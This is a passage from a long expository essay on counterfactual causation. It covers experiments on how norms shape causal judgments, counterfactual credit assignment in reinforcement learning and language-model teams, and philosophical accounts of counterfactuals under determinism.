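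All three experiments were about success, but people say "if I don't do it, someone else will" at least as often to excuse harm. Wu and Gerstenberg cite a study in which more people were willing to have a mouse killed for money when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. That shows the excuse affects how people behave, but not whether onlookers accept it.

### The professor's pen

Nobody broke a rule in any of these experiments. *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (Knobe and Fraser, 2008) describes the best-known experiment on rule-breaking. A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors have to buy their own. Both groups take them anyway, despite the receptionist's reminders. One Monday, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important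 message, but there are no pens left.

If either the professor or the assistant had left a pen on the desk, the receptionist would have had one, so both acts pass the but-for test. But people agreed much more strongly that the professor caused the problem than that the assistant did.

In *Cause, ‘Cause’, and Norm*, Schwenkler and Sievers tested a modified version in which the rule sometimes favoured the professor. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that he "caused the problem" was 5.32 when he had no right to the pens and 3.70 when he did. The researchers excluded 55 of the 126 participants for failing a comprehension check, which is a lot for such a short story, but the result agrees with several earlier studies.

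When one person breaks a rule, people may also rate someone else as less of a cause. In *Carter v. Towne* (1870), the defendant sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could get it, and the child was injured. The court found that the seller was not the cause because the relatives had been negligent, although the sale would have been the same if they had been careful.

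In *Causal Supersession*, Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues named this effect and tested it in three online experiments. The first gave 120 people a story in which Bill's wife finds the left half of a pair of bookends in an antique shop. Bill then gets the right half, either by buying it from a friend or by stealing it. People rated how much Bill and his wife each caused the couple to own the pair.

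In the second experiment, 231 people (after exclusions) read that Suzy and Billy both arrive at the office at nine and set off a motion detector. Suzy is supposed to be there then, and in one version Billy has been told to stay away. The detector needs two people to set it off in some versions and only one in others. The third experiment, with 107 people after exclusions, replaced the agents with a coin and a pair of dice. Alex wins a game after the coin lands heads and the dice total more than 2, which is nearly certain, or more than 11, which has a 1 in 36 chance. He needs both results to win in some versions and only one in others.

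The table gives average ratings, from 1 to 7, for the cause that stayed the same.

| Cause rated | Other cause normal | Other cause wrong or unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Bill's wife (both needed) | 4.78 | 3.02 |
| Suzy (both needed) | 4.11 | 2.46 |
| Suzy (either enough) | 4.62 | 4.53 |
| Coin (both needed) | 5.19 | 2.88 |
| Coin (either enough) | 4.27 | 4.46 |

These ratings do not behave like shares of a fixed total. When Bill stole the bookend, his rating rose from 5.00 to 5.68, but his wife's fell by much more, so the sum of the two dropped from 9.75 to 8.67. The Shapley value would give each of them half the credit for completing the pair, however Bill got his bookend.

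### Imagined alternatives or blame?

According to Kominsky and colleagues, norms affect which alternatives people consider. When someone breaks a rule or something unlikely happens, people readily imagine the normal thing happening instead. If the detector needs two people, Suzy's arrival set it off only because Billy came too. Billy should have stayed away, so people imagine that he did, in which case her arrival would not have set off the detector. Her causal role then looks fragile, and her rating falls. If the detector needs only one person, her arrival sets it off with or without Billy, so her rating does not fall. The graded score that Urbaniak and colleagues proposed in 2026 can also be lower for fragile causes.

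The other explanation is that people decide whom to blame and then adjust their causal judgment to fit. They blame the professor but not the assistant, so they call him the cause and are reluctant to say that she caused anything bad.

The bookends are less convincing evidence against this than Kominsky and colleagues thought. They considered owning a pair of bookends a neutral outcome that calls for no blame. But if Bill stole one of them, the couple own a stolen bookend, and people may well want to clear his wife of blame for that.

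The detector experiment is better evidence. Billy breaks the same instruction whether it takes one person or two to set off the alarm, so the wish to blame him and excuse Suzy should be about equally strong in both cases. Yet Suzy's rating falls only when it takes two. The dice experiment is better still, because people don't blame dice for a lucky roll, and the coin's rating still fell by more than two points.

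Kominsky and Phillips (2019), in *Immoral professors and malfunctioning tools*, defended the same explanation against a finding that had seemed to favour blame. When someone does wrong with a tool, people rate the person as more of a cause, but not the tool. Kominsky and Phillips found that people's views about which alternatives were relevant followed the same pattern. People did rate the tool differently as a cause when the tool itself malfunctioned, and drawing their attention directly to an alternative had a similar effect without any wrongdoing.

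There is also evidence on the other side. Schwenkler and Sievers asked the same people whether Professor Smith "took a pen", which also describes him as bringing something about. Agreement was 5.82 when he had no right to the pens and 5.97 when he did, so the rule made no detectable difference. In later experiments with other verbs, the effect of norms was often missing, and where it appeared, the verb had a negative meaning. They also cite a study of large collections of ordinary English, which suggests that people most often use "cause" to hold someone responsible for something bad. On this view, people hear "Who caused the problem?" as a question about responsibility and answer that question, so their judgments need not be distorted.

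The result for "took a pen" does not settle much on its own, as Schwenkler and Sievers acknowledge. Whether the professor took a pen does not depend on what the assistant did, so the imagined-alternatives explanation might not predict an effect there either. The results for other verbs are harder to explain this way. The dice and detector cases show that norms can change causal ratings without blame, but they do not show that blame has no effect when there is somebody to blame. Kominsky and colleagues do not dispute the earlier evidence that blame has an effect.

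### Usage as a test of definitions

Experiments like these can show whether a formal definition matches the way people talk. Without a ranking of how normal different worlds are, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition makes the professor and the assistant causes in the same sense, so it does not reproduce the pen result. The search procedures that Reyd and colleagues (2025) and Woydt and colleagues (2026) built for this definition look for causes in that sense, so they would not reproduce it either. Halpern's normality ranking could help, and the experiments are a better reason to include it than the need to fix a few awkward examples.

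But a mismatch does not always count against a definition. A list of everything the shortage depended on should include the assistant. People who name only the professor may accept that list and mention only the entry they think matters. An experimenter who asks only who "caused the problem" cannot easily tell whether people reject the list or are choosing from it.

It is also unclear whose usage a definition should match. About a third of the people in Wu and Gerstenberg's first experiment ignored replacements, and no single rule can match both their judgments and the majority's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy* describes research suggesting that intuitions can vary with a person's background, the order of the questions or passing emotions. To the extent that they do, an average rating is a poor basis for a theory.

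Agreement with people's judgments also does not show that those judgments are right. Rose, who offers a debunking explanation of ordinary causal intuitions, begins with Margaret Mead's report that a Manus adult in Papua New Guinea who heard a stone fall nearby would usually mutter "a spirit". A definition that matched this judgment would reproduce a mistake. Knobe considers a milder possibility, that people's underlying ability to judge causes is purely scientific but other factors interfere with its use.

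Sometimes we can show that a person's judgment is wrong by her own standard. In the billiard clips, the computer that generated the scene could also calculate where B would have gone without A. If B would have barely gone in, but someone thinks it would have missed and so denies that A kept it out, she has made the right comparison but mispredicted B's path.

There is no such calculation for the norm effects. An engineer who wants to know what Suzy's arrival contributed to the alarm has no reason to ask what instructions Billy had, but an employer deciding whom to reprimand does, because the natural baseline is then what each of them was supposed to do. Neither the engineer nor the employer can use Suzy's average rating of 2.46 to decide which question to ask.

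## Assigning credit to single decisions in learning systems

A chess program that makes sixty moves and wins receives a single reward for the win, which doesn't show which moves were good. This is usually called the credit assignment problem. In 1961 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described it as "distributing credit for success of a complex strategy among the many decisions" behind it. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) takes Minsky's description as its starting point.

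Most work on credit assignment belongs to *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its *policy*, the probabilities with which it picks each action in each situation. If the program wins a game in sixty moves, the simplest rule gives every move the same credit for the win. This works in the long run because good moves turn up in more wins than bad ones, but it also rewards every blunder in a won game, so learning takes a great many games. Another common rule gives more credit to actions closer in time to the reward. Li and colleagues object that, under this rule, turning over a marked test paper would get more credit for a good grade than studying did.

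### Replacing one agent's act

The same problem arises when several programs act at once and share one reward. *Difference rewards*, which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, attribute to David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, give each agent its own signal:

D = r(everyone's acts) − r(the same acts, with this agent's replaced by a default)

This is counterfactual credit with the default act as the baseline. The second term doesn't depend on what the agent did, so any change in the agent's act that raises D raises the team's reward by the same amount. But computing D requires an extra simulation for each agent, and it is often unclear which act should be the default.

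Foerster and colleagues avoided both difficulties with a method called COMA. Its baseline is an average over everything the agent might have done, weighted by how likely its policy was to do it, while the other agents' acts stay fixed:

credit = Q(s, u) − Σ π(u′) Q(s, u with this agent's act replaced by u′)

Here s is the situation, u is the list of all the agents' actions, π(u′) is the probability that the agent would choose u′, and Q is the expected total reward from that point on. A separate network called the *critic* learns to predict Q and supplies its values, so no extra simulation is needed.

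Suppose an agent chooses between two acts, taking each half the time. Given what the other agents do, the first act is worth 10 to the team and the second is worth 4. The baseline is ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7, so the first act gets a credit of +3 and the second gets −3. Difference rewards, with the second act as the default, would give the first act 6 and the second 0.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each unit was controlled by a separate agent with a narrow field of view. COMA did better on average than other methods of the same family, and its best agents were competitive with controllers that could see the whole battle. Its weak point is the critic, whose predictions of what other actions would have achieved can be wrong.

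### Why the baseline drops out of learning

The credits of +3 and 6 for the same act look like rival verdicts, but a learning program would move in the same direction with either. Many of these systems learn by *policy gradient*. After each try, the program changes its policy by

credit × (slope of the log-probability of the act it took).

Let p be the probability of the first act. The slope with respect to p is 1/p for the first act and −1/(1 − p) for the second, which at p = ½ are +2 and −2. These are the resulting updates:

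| Baseline | After the first act | After the second act | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (credits 10 and 4) | 20 | −8 | 6 |
| Average over both acts (3 and −3) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second act as default (6 and 0) | 12 | 0 | 6 |

The average is 6 every time, and 6 is correct, because the team's expected reward is 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p. In general, subtracting a baseline b changes the average update by

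b × Σ π(a) × (slope of log π(a)) = b × (slope of Σ π(a)) = 0,

since the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the policy is. This works only if b is the same for every act. If we subtracted 10 after the first act and 4 after the second, all credits would be zero and the program would learn nothing.

The baseline reduces the noise in the updates. Without one, the first act pushes the policy the right way and the second pushes it the wrong way, but less strongly, so the program has to average over many tries to find the difference. With a baseline of 7, every try pushes the policy the right way.

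### Skill, luck and hindsight

Assigning credit over time is harder because later choices and chance events come between an action and its reward. Li and colleagues built a small task to test this. The program's first action takes it to one of two branches. On the skill branch, its last action determines whether it gets a reward of 1 or nothing. On the luck branch, a coin flip determines the reward regardless of what the program does later.

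One family of methods works backwards from the result. Hindsight credit assignment, which Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the ratio

P(act | situation, what happened later) / P(act | situation).

If the later events make it more likely in retrospect that the program chose this act, the ratio is above 1 and the act gets credit. Counterfactual contribution analysis, from Alexander Meulemans and colleagues in 2023, works similarly, but the later event can be the reward itself or a learned summary of it. Li and colleagues point out that "counterfactual" in this literature means conditioning on what happened later, rather than supposing a different act and working out what would have followed from it.

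The ratio can fail to credit the choice of the skill branch. While the program still acts at random, it wins half the time on either branch, so a win is no evidence about which branch it chose. The ratio for the first action is therefore 1, and that action gets no credit, even in a run where the program then played the skill branch correctly.

Li and colleagues instead replay the run, replacing the actions at a chosen set of steps with draws from a baseline policy. The replay keeps the program's other actions while its state matches the real run, and keeps the results of chance while both state and actions match. Once it departs from the real run, it draws both anew. The value of the set is the actual reward minus the reward in the replay, and each step's credit is its Shapley value, with the steps of one agent treated as the members of a team.

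Cut the task down to its two important decisions, let the program act at random, and use its own policy as the baseline. Take a run that chose the skill branch and won. If we replace only the first action, half the replacements choose the skill branch again and win, and the other half go to the luck branch and win half the time. The average reward is ¾, so the first action contributed ¼. If we had already replaced the last action, the run would win half the time on either branch, and the first action contributed 0. Its credit is the average of the two, or 1/8. The same calculation gives the other entries:

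| Run | Credit for first action | Credit for last action |
|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, wins | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Skill branch, loses | −1/8 | −3/8 |
| Luck branch, wins | 1/4 | 0 |
| Luck branch, loses | −1/4 | 0 |

The last action gets no credit on the luck branch, which is correct. The first action gets 1/8 in a winning skill run and an average of 0 on the luck branch. Li and colleagues report that no other method they compared gave the first action more credit for skill than for luck. But in a single lucky win the first action gets 1/4, more than it gets in a skilful one. As with Rosa's drain, credit computed in hindsight includes luck, and only averaging over runs removes it.

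The credits in each run add up to the actual reward minus the reward of a replay with every action replaced. Because the replacement actions are independent of the program's own, the replay's reward is again a baseline, and the total credit gives the same average update as the original reward. Li and colleagues also state this result for the separate credits, but their proof seems to cover only the total. In the table, the last action on the skill branch gets ±3/8, whereas comparing its values of 1 and 0 with their average gives ±½. The sign is right, so the program should still learn the right action, though with smaller updates.

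### What the replays gained in training

If the average update is roughly the same, replays can help only by reducing noise. Li and colleagues give a one-step example in which the reward is 100 if a fair coin lands heads, plus 1 if the program takes the better action. The reward has a variance of 2,500, nearly all of it from the coin, so a program learning only from rewards would need thousands of tries to detect the extra 1. If two runs share a coin toss but take different actions, their rewards always differ by exactly 1.

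Li and colleagues ran the full skill-and-luck task with 100 steps, at most two of which mattered, and 50 training runs for each method. They compared their replay method with two standard policy-gradient algorithms, REINFORCE and PPO, and eight methods designed for credit assignment. Without added noise, several of the others did as well as the replay method or better, and Li and colleagues attributed its slight shortfall to using only one replay per run. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, the others got worse and the replay method outperformed them all. Each replay doubled the work in a run, but the method needed at most a quarter as many runs.

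The advantage was clearest in a variant where only the first of 100 actions counted and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. Over 1,000 training runs per condition, the replay method found the right action every time, REINFORCE about 58% of the time, and PPO about 5%.

Their lock task tests delay instead of noise. The program must choose the correct action at each of up to 25 positions to receive a reward of 1 at the end. At each position it can also take a shortcut, which ends the run at once and gives a reward of slightly less than 0.5. Methods that pass credit back one step per run are slow to reach the first position, and by then the program may have learned to take the shortcut. Li and colleagues gave every method one perfect run to start from, to test whether it could learn from a known success.

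All the other methods had collapsed by a chain length of 15 positions. The replay method kept working on longer chains, but only when combined with a rule for revisiting the runs with the largest credits, and it too got worse on the longest ones. It used 16 replays for every real run, so although it needed fewer real runs than the other methods, it didn't use less simulation in total. On a long chain, a replay that changes several actions almost always breaks the sequence and earns nothing, so most replays provide little information.

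The third task, DoorKey, shows how much the credits depend on the baseline policy. In a small grid world, the program picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal, which takes 13 steps if it makes no mistakes. Li and colleagues computed the credit for each step of such a run against two baselines. The credit is spread almost evenly when the baseline policy acts at random, because a random agent would probably have failed at any step. It tapers off after the door opens, when even a random agent has some chance of wandering to the goal.

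The other baseline was a policy that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls. Once the door is open, this policy would have taken the same steps as the program, so the second half of the run gets almost no credit, unlike under the first baseline. The credit goes in equal parts to picking up the key, opening the door and the steps in the first room that the baseline would have got wrong. Although picking up the key brings no reward by itself, under either baseline it earns about as much credit as opening the door five steps later.

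These environments are all tiny, and Li and colleagues list trials on standard video games and simulated robots as future work. Their method needs a simulator that they can reset to an earlier state, which rules out most of the settings in earlier sections.

### Removing an agent or resampling its message

Researchers now face the same problem with teams of language models, in which one model might plan a solution and another write it out. The team gets one reward for the final answer, and each act to be credited is a whole message. There are too many possible messages to list, so COMA's average over all acts has to be replaced by an average over a sample of messages.

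The comparison that needs the least computation is to remove one of the models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and answers. The Thinker's credit is the pair's reward minus the reward when the Solver answers alone. If the Solver would have been right anyway, the Thinker gets no credit, which discourages free-riding. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to mark, so the Solver's credit combines the team's result with its own result when it answers alone.

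The gains were modest and uneven. For all four base models in the main comparison, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, was 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points higher than when both models received the same reward. On AMC23, a smaller set of competition problems, three of the pairs improved by 10 to 15 points and the fourth fell from 57.5% to 45%. Under a different training algorithm, a pair built on the model OLMo 3 scored 84.4% on MATH500, below the 87.0% it reached with shared rewards. The method also used more computation than shared rewards because it generated extra solo answers.

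Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) object in *The Trace Is the State* that removal measures the value of having the agent there at all, when training needs the value of the particular message it sent. Suppose a planner's messages lead to a correct answer 70% of the time on average, one particular message does so 80% of the time, and a blank message does so 50% of the time. The particular message is worth 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 more than the planner's usual output. Removal compares it with the blank message instead and gives it 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The extra 0.2 arises because the next model would never normally receive a blank message, and more runs will not shrink it.

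Chen and colleagues call this a bias, and it is one if we want to compare credit between agents or between points in a run, because each point has its own offset. But the offset is the same for every message the planner might have sent at that point, so it doesn't change how those messages rank. It also doesn't bias the training updates. Li, Tian and colleagues prove that removal leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the solo result doesn't depend on the removed agent's message, which is the same argument as the one about 7 and 4. They also prove that removal reduces noise only if the solo result is a better baseline than zero, which it may not be.

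Chen and colleagues propose an alternative called C3, which goes back to the point where a model wrote a message, samples several other messages from the same model, and lets the rest of the team finish the job after each one. A message's credit is its average result minus the average result of the others. They checked these credits against a reference based on 16 continuations per message. With four continuations per message, C3's ranking of the messages had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, compared with 0.29 for a critic that learned from the same runs. Two references built this way had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other.

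They then trained a two-model team on mathematics problems with each kind of credit, five times per method. With answers limited to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), accuracy on MATH500 was 82.8% with C3, 74.5% with one score shared across the whole run and 69.3% with a critic. The methods scored almost the same on easier school problems. In another test with longer answers, C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than the critic-based method because it regenerates only what comes after the message being evaluated. That test trained a single model per method, so it is weaker evidence about accuracy.

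The method may not extend far beyond small teams. Chen and colleagues split the continuations into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the opening messages the same way. The correlation was 0.64 in a team of two, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. The number of agents did not itself affect the noise in each credit. But in the chain of ten, the opening message hardly affected the final answer, so there was almost nothing to rank.

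### The same luck with a different choice

C3 uses fresh random numbers for each continuation, so the difference between two continuations is partly luck. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) removes much of that luck by replaying the random numbers too. It uses a single model that answers questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The search engine and the marking are deterministic, so the only randomness in a run comes from sampling the model's words.

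A language model gives every possible next token a score. One standard way to sample a token is to add a random number to each score and pick the token with the highest total. If we store the random numbers, the question, the model and those numbers determine the whole run. To find the credit for one search query, Surio and colleagues draw a different query with fresh numbers, then let the model continue with the original numbers for all later turns. They call the resulting run a twin. The query's credit is the original run's score minus the twin's.

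Surio and colleagues label each stored number by its turn, its line and its position in the line, so the next turn starts with the same numbers however long the query was. If the model instead read the numbers in order, one extra word in a new query would shift every later number by one place, and the two runs would soon have nothing in common.

On average, a twin gives the same credit as an independent rerun, but with less noise:

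variance with a twin = (1 − ρ) × variance with an independent rerun

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of the two runs. It averaged 0.57 and was highest, at 0.72, for decisions that made little difference. Correlation helps most with these decisions, because a reworded query that finds the same documents should get a credit of zero. If the two runs have independent luck, one may succeed and the other fail by chance, and the query then gets +1 or −1.

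Surio and colleagues checked 1,036 decisions against estimates from 128 reruns each. Among decisions that mattered at all, twins gave credit with the wrong sign 6.9% of the time, compared with 21.7% for independent reruns of the same kind and 31.8% for giving every step the credit for the whole run. Performance after training improved less. Averaged over seven sets of questions, a model with 3 billion parameters gave the exact right answer 42.7% of the time after training with twins, 41.0% with the best rival method and 37.4% with the shared-credit method, which generated about 40% fewer tokens. Making the luck independent, with everything else unchanged, lowered the score to 41.2%. The inventors did these tests themselves, using runs of at most eight searches, and the correlation between twins weakens as runs get longer.

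### When the counterfactual is an experiment

The forest researchers could not go back and leave the same forest unprotected. Someone running a program can save its state, change one decision and run it again, testing the counterfactual in an experiment with an almost perfect control.

Assigning credit by rerunning a program depends on having saved everything that affects what follows. Chen and colleagues distinguish three situations. If the record includes every relevant message, search result and stored memory, a rerun is exact. If some component is random but can be redrawn from the same distribution, the credit is still right on average but noisier. If something relevant is missing, such as a change the program made to an outside website, they offer no guarantee. Surio and colleagues found a similar limit when they replaced 30% of the retrieved passages at random. The correlation between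 twins dropped to 0.36, but twins still did better than independent reruns.

Even with a perfect record of a run, whether that run would have failed with another query can depend on how a programmer set up the random numbers. Suppose one version of the search model attaches random numbers to words by turn and line, and another attaches them in a single sequence. Both choose every word with the same probabilities, so we could not tell them apart by observing ordinary runs. But their twins differ, with a correlation of 0.57 in the first version and 0.29 in the second. The average credit for the query is the same in both. Li, Lee and Bareinboim make a similar choice when they assume that chance events in different states are independent. For a program, we can at least look up which arrangement it uses. Rosa's valve and the surgeon's operation have no such code to check and no saved state to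 restore, so we need a model of the world to estimate what would have happened.

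## Saying what would have happened otherwise when everything is determined

If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature together fix every act, so a different act would require either a different past or a violation of those laws.

### A row of cells

Imagine a world made of an endless row of numbered cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. Its only law is that each value moves one cell to the right at every step. The value now in cell 5 was in cell 4 one step ago and will be in cell 6 one step from now, so the whole row at any step determines the row at every other step.

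Suppose that every cell always holds 0, and we ask what would have been different if cell 5 had held a 1 now. If the law always held, the 1 must have come from cell 4, before that from cell 3, and so on back forever. If the past was the same, the law must have failed once, because the 1 appeared in cell 5 without coming from cell 4.

| Step | Where the 1 is if the law fails once | Where the 1 is if the past differs |
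|---|---|---|
| Two steps ago | nowhere | cell 3 |
| One step ago | nowhere | cell 4 |
| Now | cell 5 | cell 5 |
| One step from now | cell 6 | cell 6 |

The middle column uses the *small-miracle reading* of "had she acted otherwise", which holds the past fixed and allows a local violation of the actual laws. The last column uses the *changed-past reading*, which holds the laws fixed and lets the past differ. The two columns are the same from now on, so in this world both readings give the same credit for later events.

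We can turn the row into a causal model by giving every cell at every step its own variable. If x(i, t) is the value of cell i at step t, the equations are

x(i, t + 1) = x(i − 1, t).

An intervention that sets cell 5 to 1 now deletes one of these equations, and the result is the middle column. So when a model includes every detail of a world, an intervention amounts to a "small miracle", a local violation of that world's laws.

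Practical models leave out nearly everything. In the warehouse model, the equation C = H meant that Rosa closed the valve whenever she heard the water, and nothing in the model represented the state of her brain. If a few of her nerve cells had been in a slightly different state, she might have heard the water and walked on without breaking any physical law. Deleting C = H therefore leaves open how she came to act differently, and doesn't commit us to a miracle. Philosophers disagree about how to explain that difference.

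### Lewis's small miracle

David Lewis defended the small-miracle reading in "Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow" (1979). In *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016), Dorr illustrates Lewis's view with a reader who might have blinked once more than she did. If she had, history would have been the same until a few seconds before the extra blink. Then a small miracle, probably inside her head, would have led to the blink, and the actual laws would have held from then on.

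This fits the way people usually reason. Someone who says "if John had forgotten his breakfast today, it would have been the first time in months" relies on what John actually did in those months. Lewis doubted that those facts could stay the same in a world where John forgot his breakfast and the actual laws held. Small differences tend to grow into large ones, so he found it hard to imagine two deterministic worlds like ours staying only slightly different for long.

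But if we allow one miracle, we need a reason to rule out a second. We would say that if President Nixon had pressed a button that launches nuclear missiles, there would have been a war. Yet Lewis held that counterfactuals are about the worlds most similar to ours, and a world where a second small miracle stops the signal in the wire is much more like ours than one with a war. Jonathan Bennett's *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* (1984) points out that banning miracles would solve this problem.

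Lewis solved it differently, by ranking worlds on exact match with the actual world and giving little or no weight to rough resemblance. Even if no war had followed, Nixon's pressing the button would have left fingerprints on it and a click on a tape recording, and light from the scene would have escaped into space. Only a large and widespread miracle could remove every trace. Lewis thought this also explained why the future depends on the present and the past does not, since a world can diverge from actual history through a small miracle but needs a large one to rejoin it.

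Critics found that rejoining the actual course of events can be as easy as departing from it. The laws for particles work in both directions of time, so if we take the world just after someone has fried an egg, move a few molecules slightly and trace events backwards, we can arrive at a very different past. A small miracle would then be enough to join that past to the actual future. Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, judges that Lewis's special standards of similarity did not succeed.

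The small-miracle reading also seems to give people astonishing powers. If Rosa could have left the valve open, she could have done something that would have required a breach of natural law. Uzquiano, in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?*, quotes the opponent whom Lewis imagined in his 1981 paper of the same title, who asks whether Lewis can also bend spoons. Lewis replied by separating two claims:

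- There is an act I can perform, and some law would have been broken if I had performed it.
- I am able to break a law.

He accepted only the first. If Rosa had walked past the valve, the breach would have occurred earlier, in her nerve cells, and her act would neither have been the breach nor have caused it. But if she could bend spoons by staring at them, her staring would cause a breach.

Pruss (2010) explains in *Lewis on what we can do* that Lewis has to deny that if I can do A, and B would be the case if I did A, then I can make B happen. This principle has everyday counterexamples. Rosa can walk to the station, and the sun would be shining if she did, but she can't make the sun shine. That case is easy because the sun is shining anyway. It is harder to deny that she can make the miracle happen, because it would have occurred only if she had acted differently.

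Beebee (2018), in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, defends Lewis against the charge that acting freely in a deterministic world would require an ability to perform miracles. But she argues that Lewis's view of laws leaves him unable to rule out such an ability, because he took laws to be the best summary of what happens, and a summary does not prevent anything. Her remedy is a broadly conditional account of abilities, on which what someone can do depends on what would happen under suitable conditions, such as if they tried. People who think determinism rules out free action tend to reject such accounts.

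### Keeping the laws and changing the past

Dorr thinks it is better to give up the assumption that the past would have been the same than the assumption that the laws would have held. Suppose that Frank, a philosopher of physics, has spent his career defending a deterministic law, L, which is true. On the small-miracle reading, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, L would have had an exception, so it would have been false and his whole career would have been devoted to a mistake. That is very hard to believe. Frank could also console himself about any foolish thing he did by thinking that his career would have been devoted to a mistake if he hadn't done it.

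Someone might turn the same argument against the changed-past reading. On that reading, the early universe would have been different if Frank had been given his water, so anyone who had staked a career on the right description of it would have been wrong. But the description would have to be detailed enough to imply, together with L, that there was no glass on the lectern. It would have to specify huge numbers of particles to very many decimal places, and no human being could formulate it.

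The closest case Dorr can construct is Lavinia, who devotes her career to the claim that the first million years of history, whatever they were like, together with L, rule out a glass on this lectern today. It doesn't seem strange that a glass of water would have ruined *her* career. The argument works because the laws are probably simple and the past is certainly complicated.

Dorr also has an answer to Lewis's doubt about lawful worlds that stay close to ours. Let p be the state of the universe at the start, F(x, p) the state that follows from p by the laws after a time x, and d a measure of how much two states differ. In our best deterministic theories F is continuous. It follows that for any finite time T and any margin ε, however small, every starting state p′ close enough to p satisfies

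d(F(x, p′), F(x, p)) < ε for all x from 0 to T.

There are therefore lawful worlds that stay as close to ours as we like, for as long as we like. Dorr also needs one of them to depart from ours at the right moment. Because small differences grow rapidly, worlds that are almost identical until 2 a.m. can differ greatly a few seconds later.

The row of cells can illustrate this if people notice only cells from 5 upwards. In the changed-past world, the 1 approaches from the left unseen, and nobody could tell that world from the actual one until now. Roulette wheels are a real example, since tiny differences in the spin determine the number. Dorr infers that for any spin, and for each number the ball didn't land on, there is a lawful world that matches ours very closely until the spin but in which the ball lands on that number. He expects the same of firing nerve cells, which would give Rosa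 a lawful way to leave the valve open.

The inference relies on an unproved conjecture that a system's large-scale past and future are approximately independent, given its present large-scale state. Physicists make the same kind of assumption when they derive equations for gases, and the accuracy of those equations is some evidence for it.

Some suppositions still need a large change. "If a big comet had hit Washington yesterday afternoon, the United States would have been left without a president" seems true if everyone in the line of succession was in the city. But all the big comets are far away, so one would have had to be on a different course for weeks or years. Astronomers would probably have seen it coming, and the government would have left. Dorr is willing to say that the claim is false. He also suggests that we could hold fixed what the astronomers saw and suppose that freak arrangements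 of air molecules bent the comet's light away from their telescopes. That would break no law of nature, but it is hardly more natural than a miracle.

Dorr's view also seems to imply that Rosa could affect the past, because microscopic facts about the year 1900 would have been different if she had left the valve open. Dorr replies that Lewis faces the same difficulty. Lewis's miracle happens a little before the act, so the moments leading up to the act also depend on it. Both have to accept that one event can depend counterfactually on another without being its effect. Counterfactual credit is still correct as long as V doesn't depend on exactly where particular atoms were in 1900.

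### Why changes spread forward

The laws for particles work the same way in both directions of time, yet a different choice today would change a great deal tomorrow and almost nothing we could notice about yesterday. The philosophers David Albert, Barry Loewer and Douglas Kutach trace this difference to the early universe. *Entropy* measures, roughly, how many arrangements of particles would look the same on a large scale. Gas has lower entropy when it is squeezed into a corner than when it fills the room. The *past hypothesis* is that the universe began with very low entropy.

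To evaluate a counterfactual, Albert and Loewer hold fixed the laws, the past hypothesis and the large-scale state of the world at the relevant time, apart from the supposed change, and consider which histories are then probable. Any past must lead from the universe's special starting state to the footprints, photographs and memories that exist now, so it has little room to differ noticeably. No similar condition applies to how the universe ends, so the future can vary much more.

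Kutach, in *The Physical Foundations of Causation*, argues that this asymmetry appears only when we describe the world coarsely. Under deterministic laws, the exact present state settles the exact past as firmly as the future. If we knew every particle's position and velocity in a tank of spread-out gas, we could work out that the gas had escaped from a small canister a minute earlier, but we couldn't work this out from its temperature and pressure alone. Kutach concludes that the everyday idea of causation combines necessitation, which holds only between exact states, with the rule that causes come before their effects, which holds only under coarse descriptions.

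On his account, Suzy's throw and Billy's are both, loosely speaking, causes of the broken bottle, but we have practical reasons, based on the physics, to attach much more importance to Suzy's. This distinction is much weaker than the one in the modified Halpern–Pearl definition.

Holding so little of the past fixed has a strange result in Albert and Loewer's version. Suppose that Atlantis existed but left no large-scale trace. Most histories that fit the starting state and the present world then contain no Atlantis. So "if I had raised my arm, Atlantis would never have existed" is probably true, and someone who kept her arm down gets counterfactual credit for Atlantis's existence. Albert and Loewer tolerate this because they don't want to write a direction of time into the meaning of counterfactuals. Dorr sees no deep reason to follow them and instead holds fixed the whole approximate course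 of history.

Fernandes (2024), in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, objects more generally that Lewis, Albert and Loewer judge a method mainly by whether it reproduces our intuitions and treats past and future neutrally. A method can do both without explaining why anyone should care about its results, and its designer may have worked backwards from the answers she wanted. The world also contains many differences between past and future, and a neutral method may pick up the wrong one. Fernandes thinks we should first identify what counterfactuals are for.

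Her own proposal is for reasoning about evidence. We rewind to the *branchpoint*, the latest time at which the supposed event A was as close as it ever came to having a 50% chance. The probability of a consequence C is then

P(C | A and the relevant states up to the branchpoint).

We don't need to suppose a miracle, and we can suppose that the recent past was different where that is the natural explanation. If your friend Clare had failed to meet you at a café, some mishap would have delayed her, and she would probably have sent you a message.

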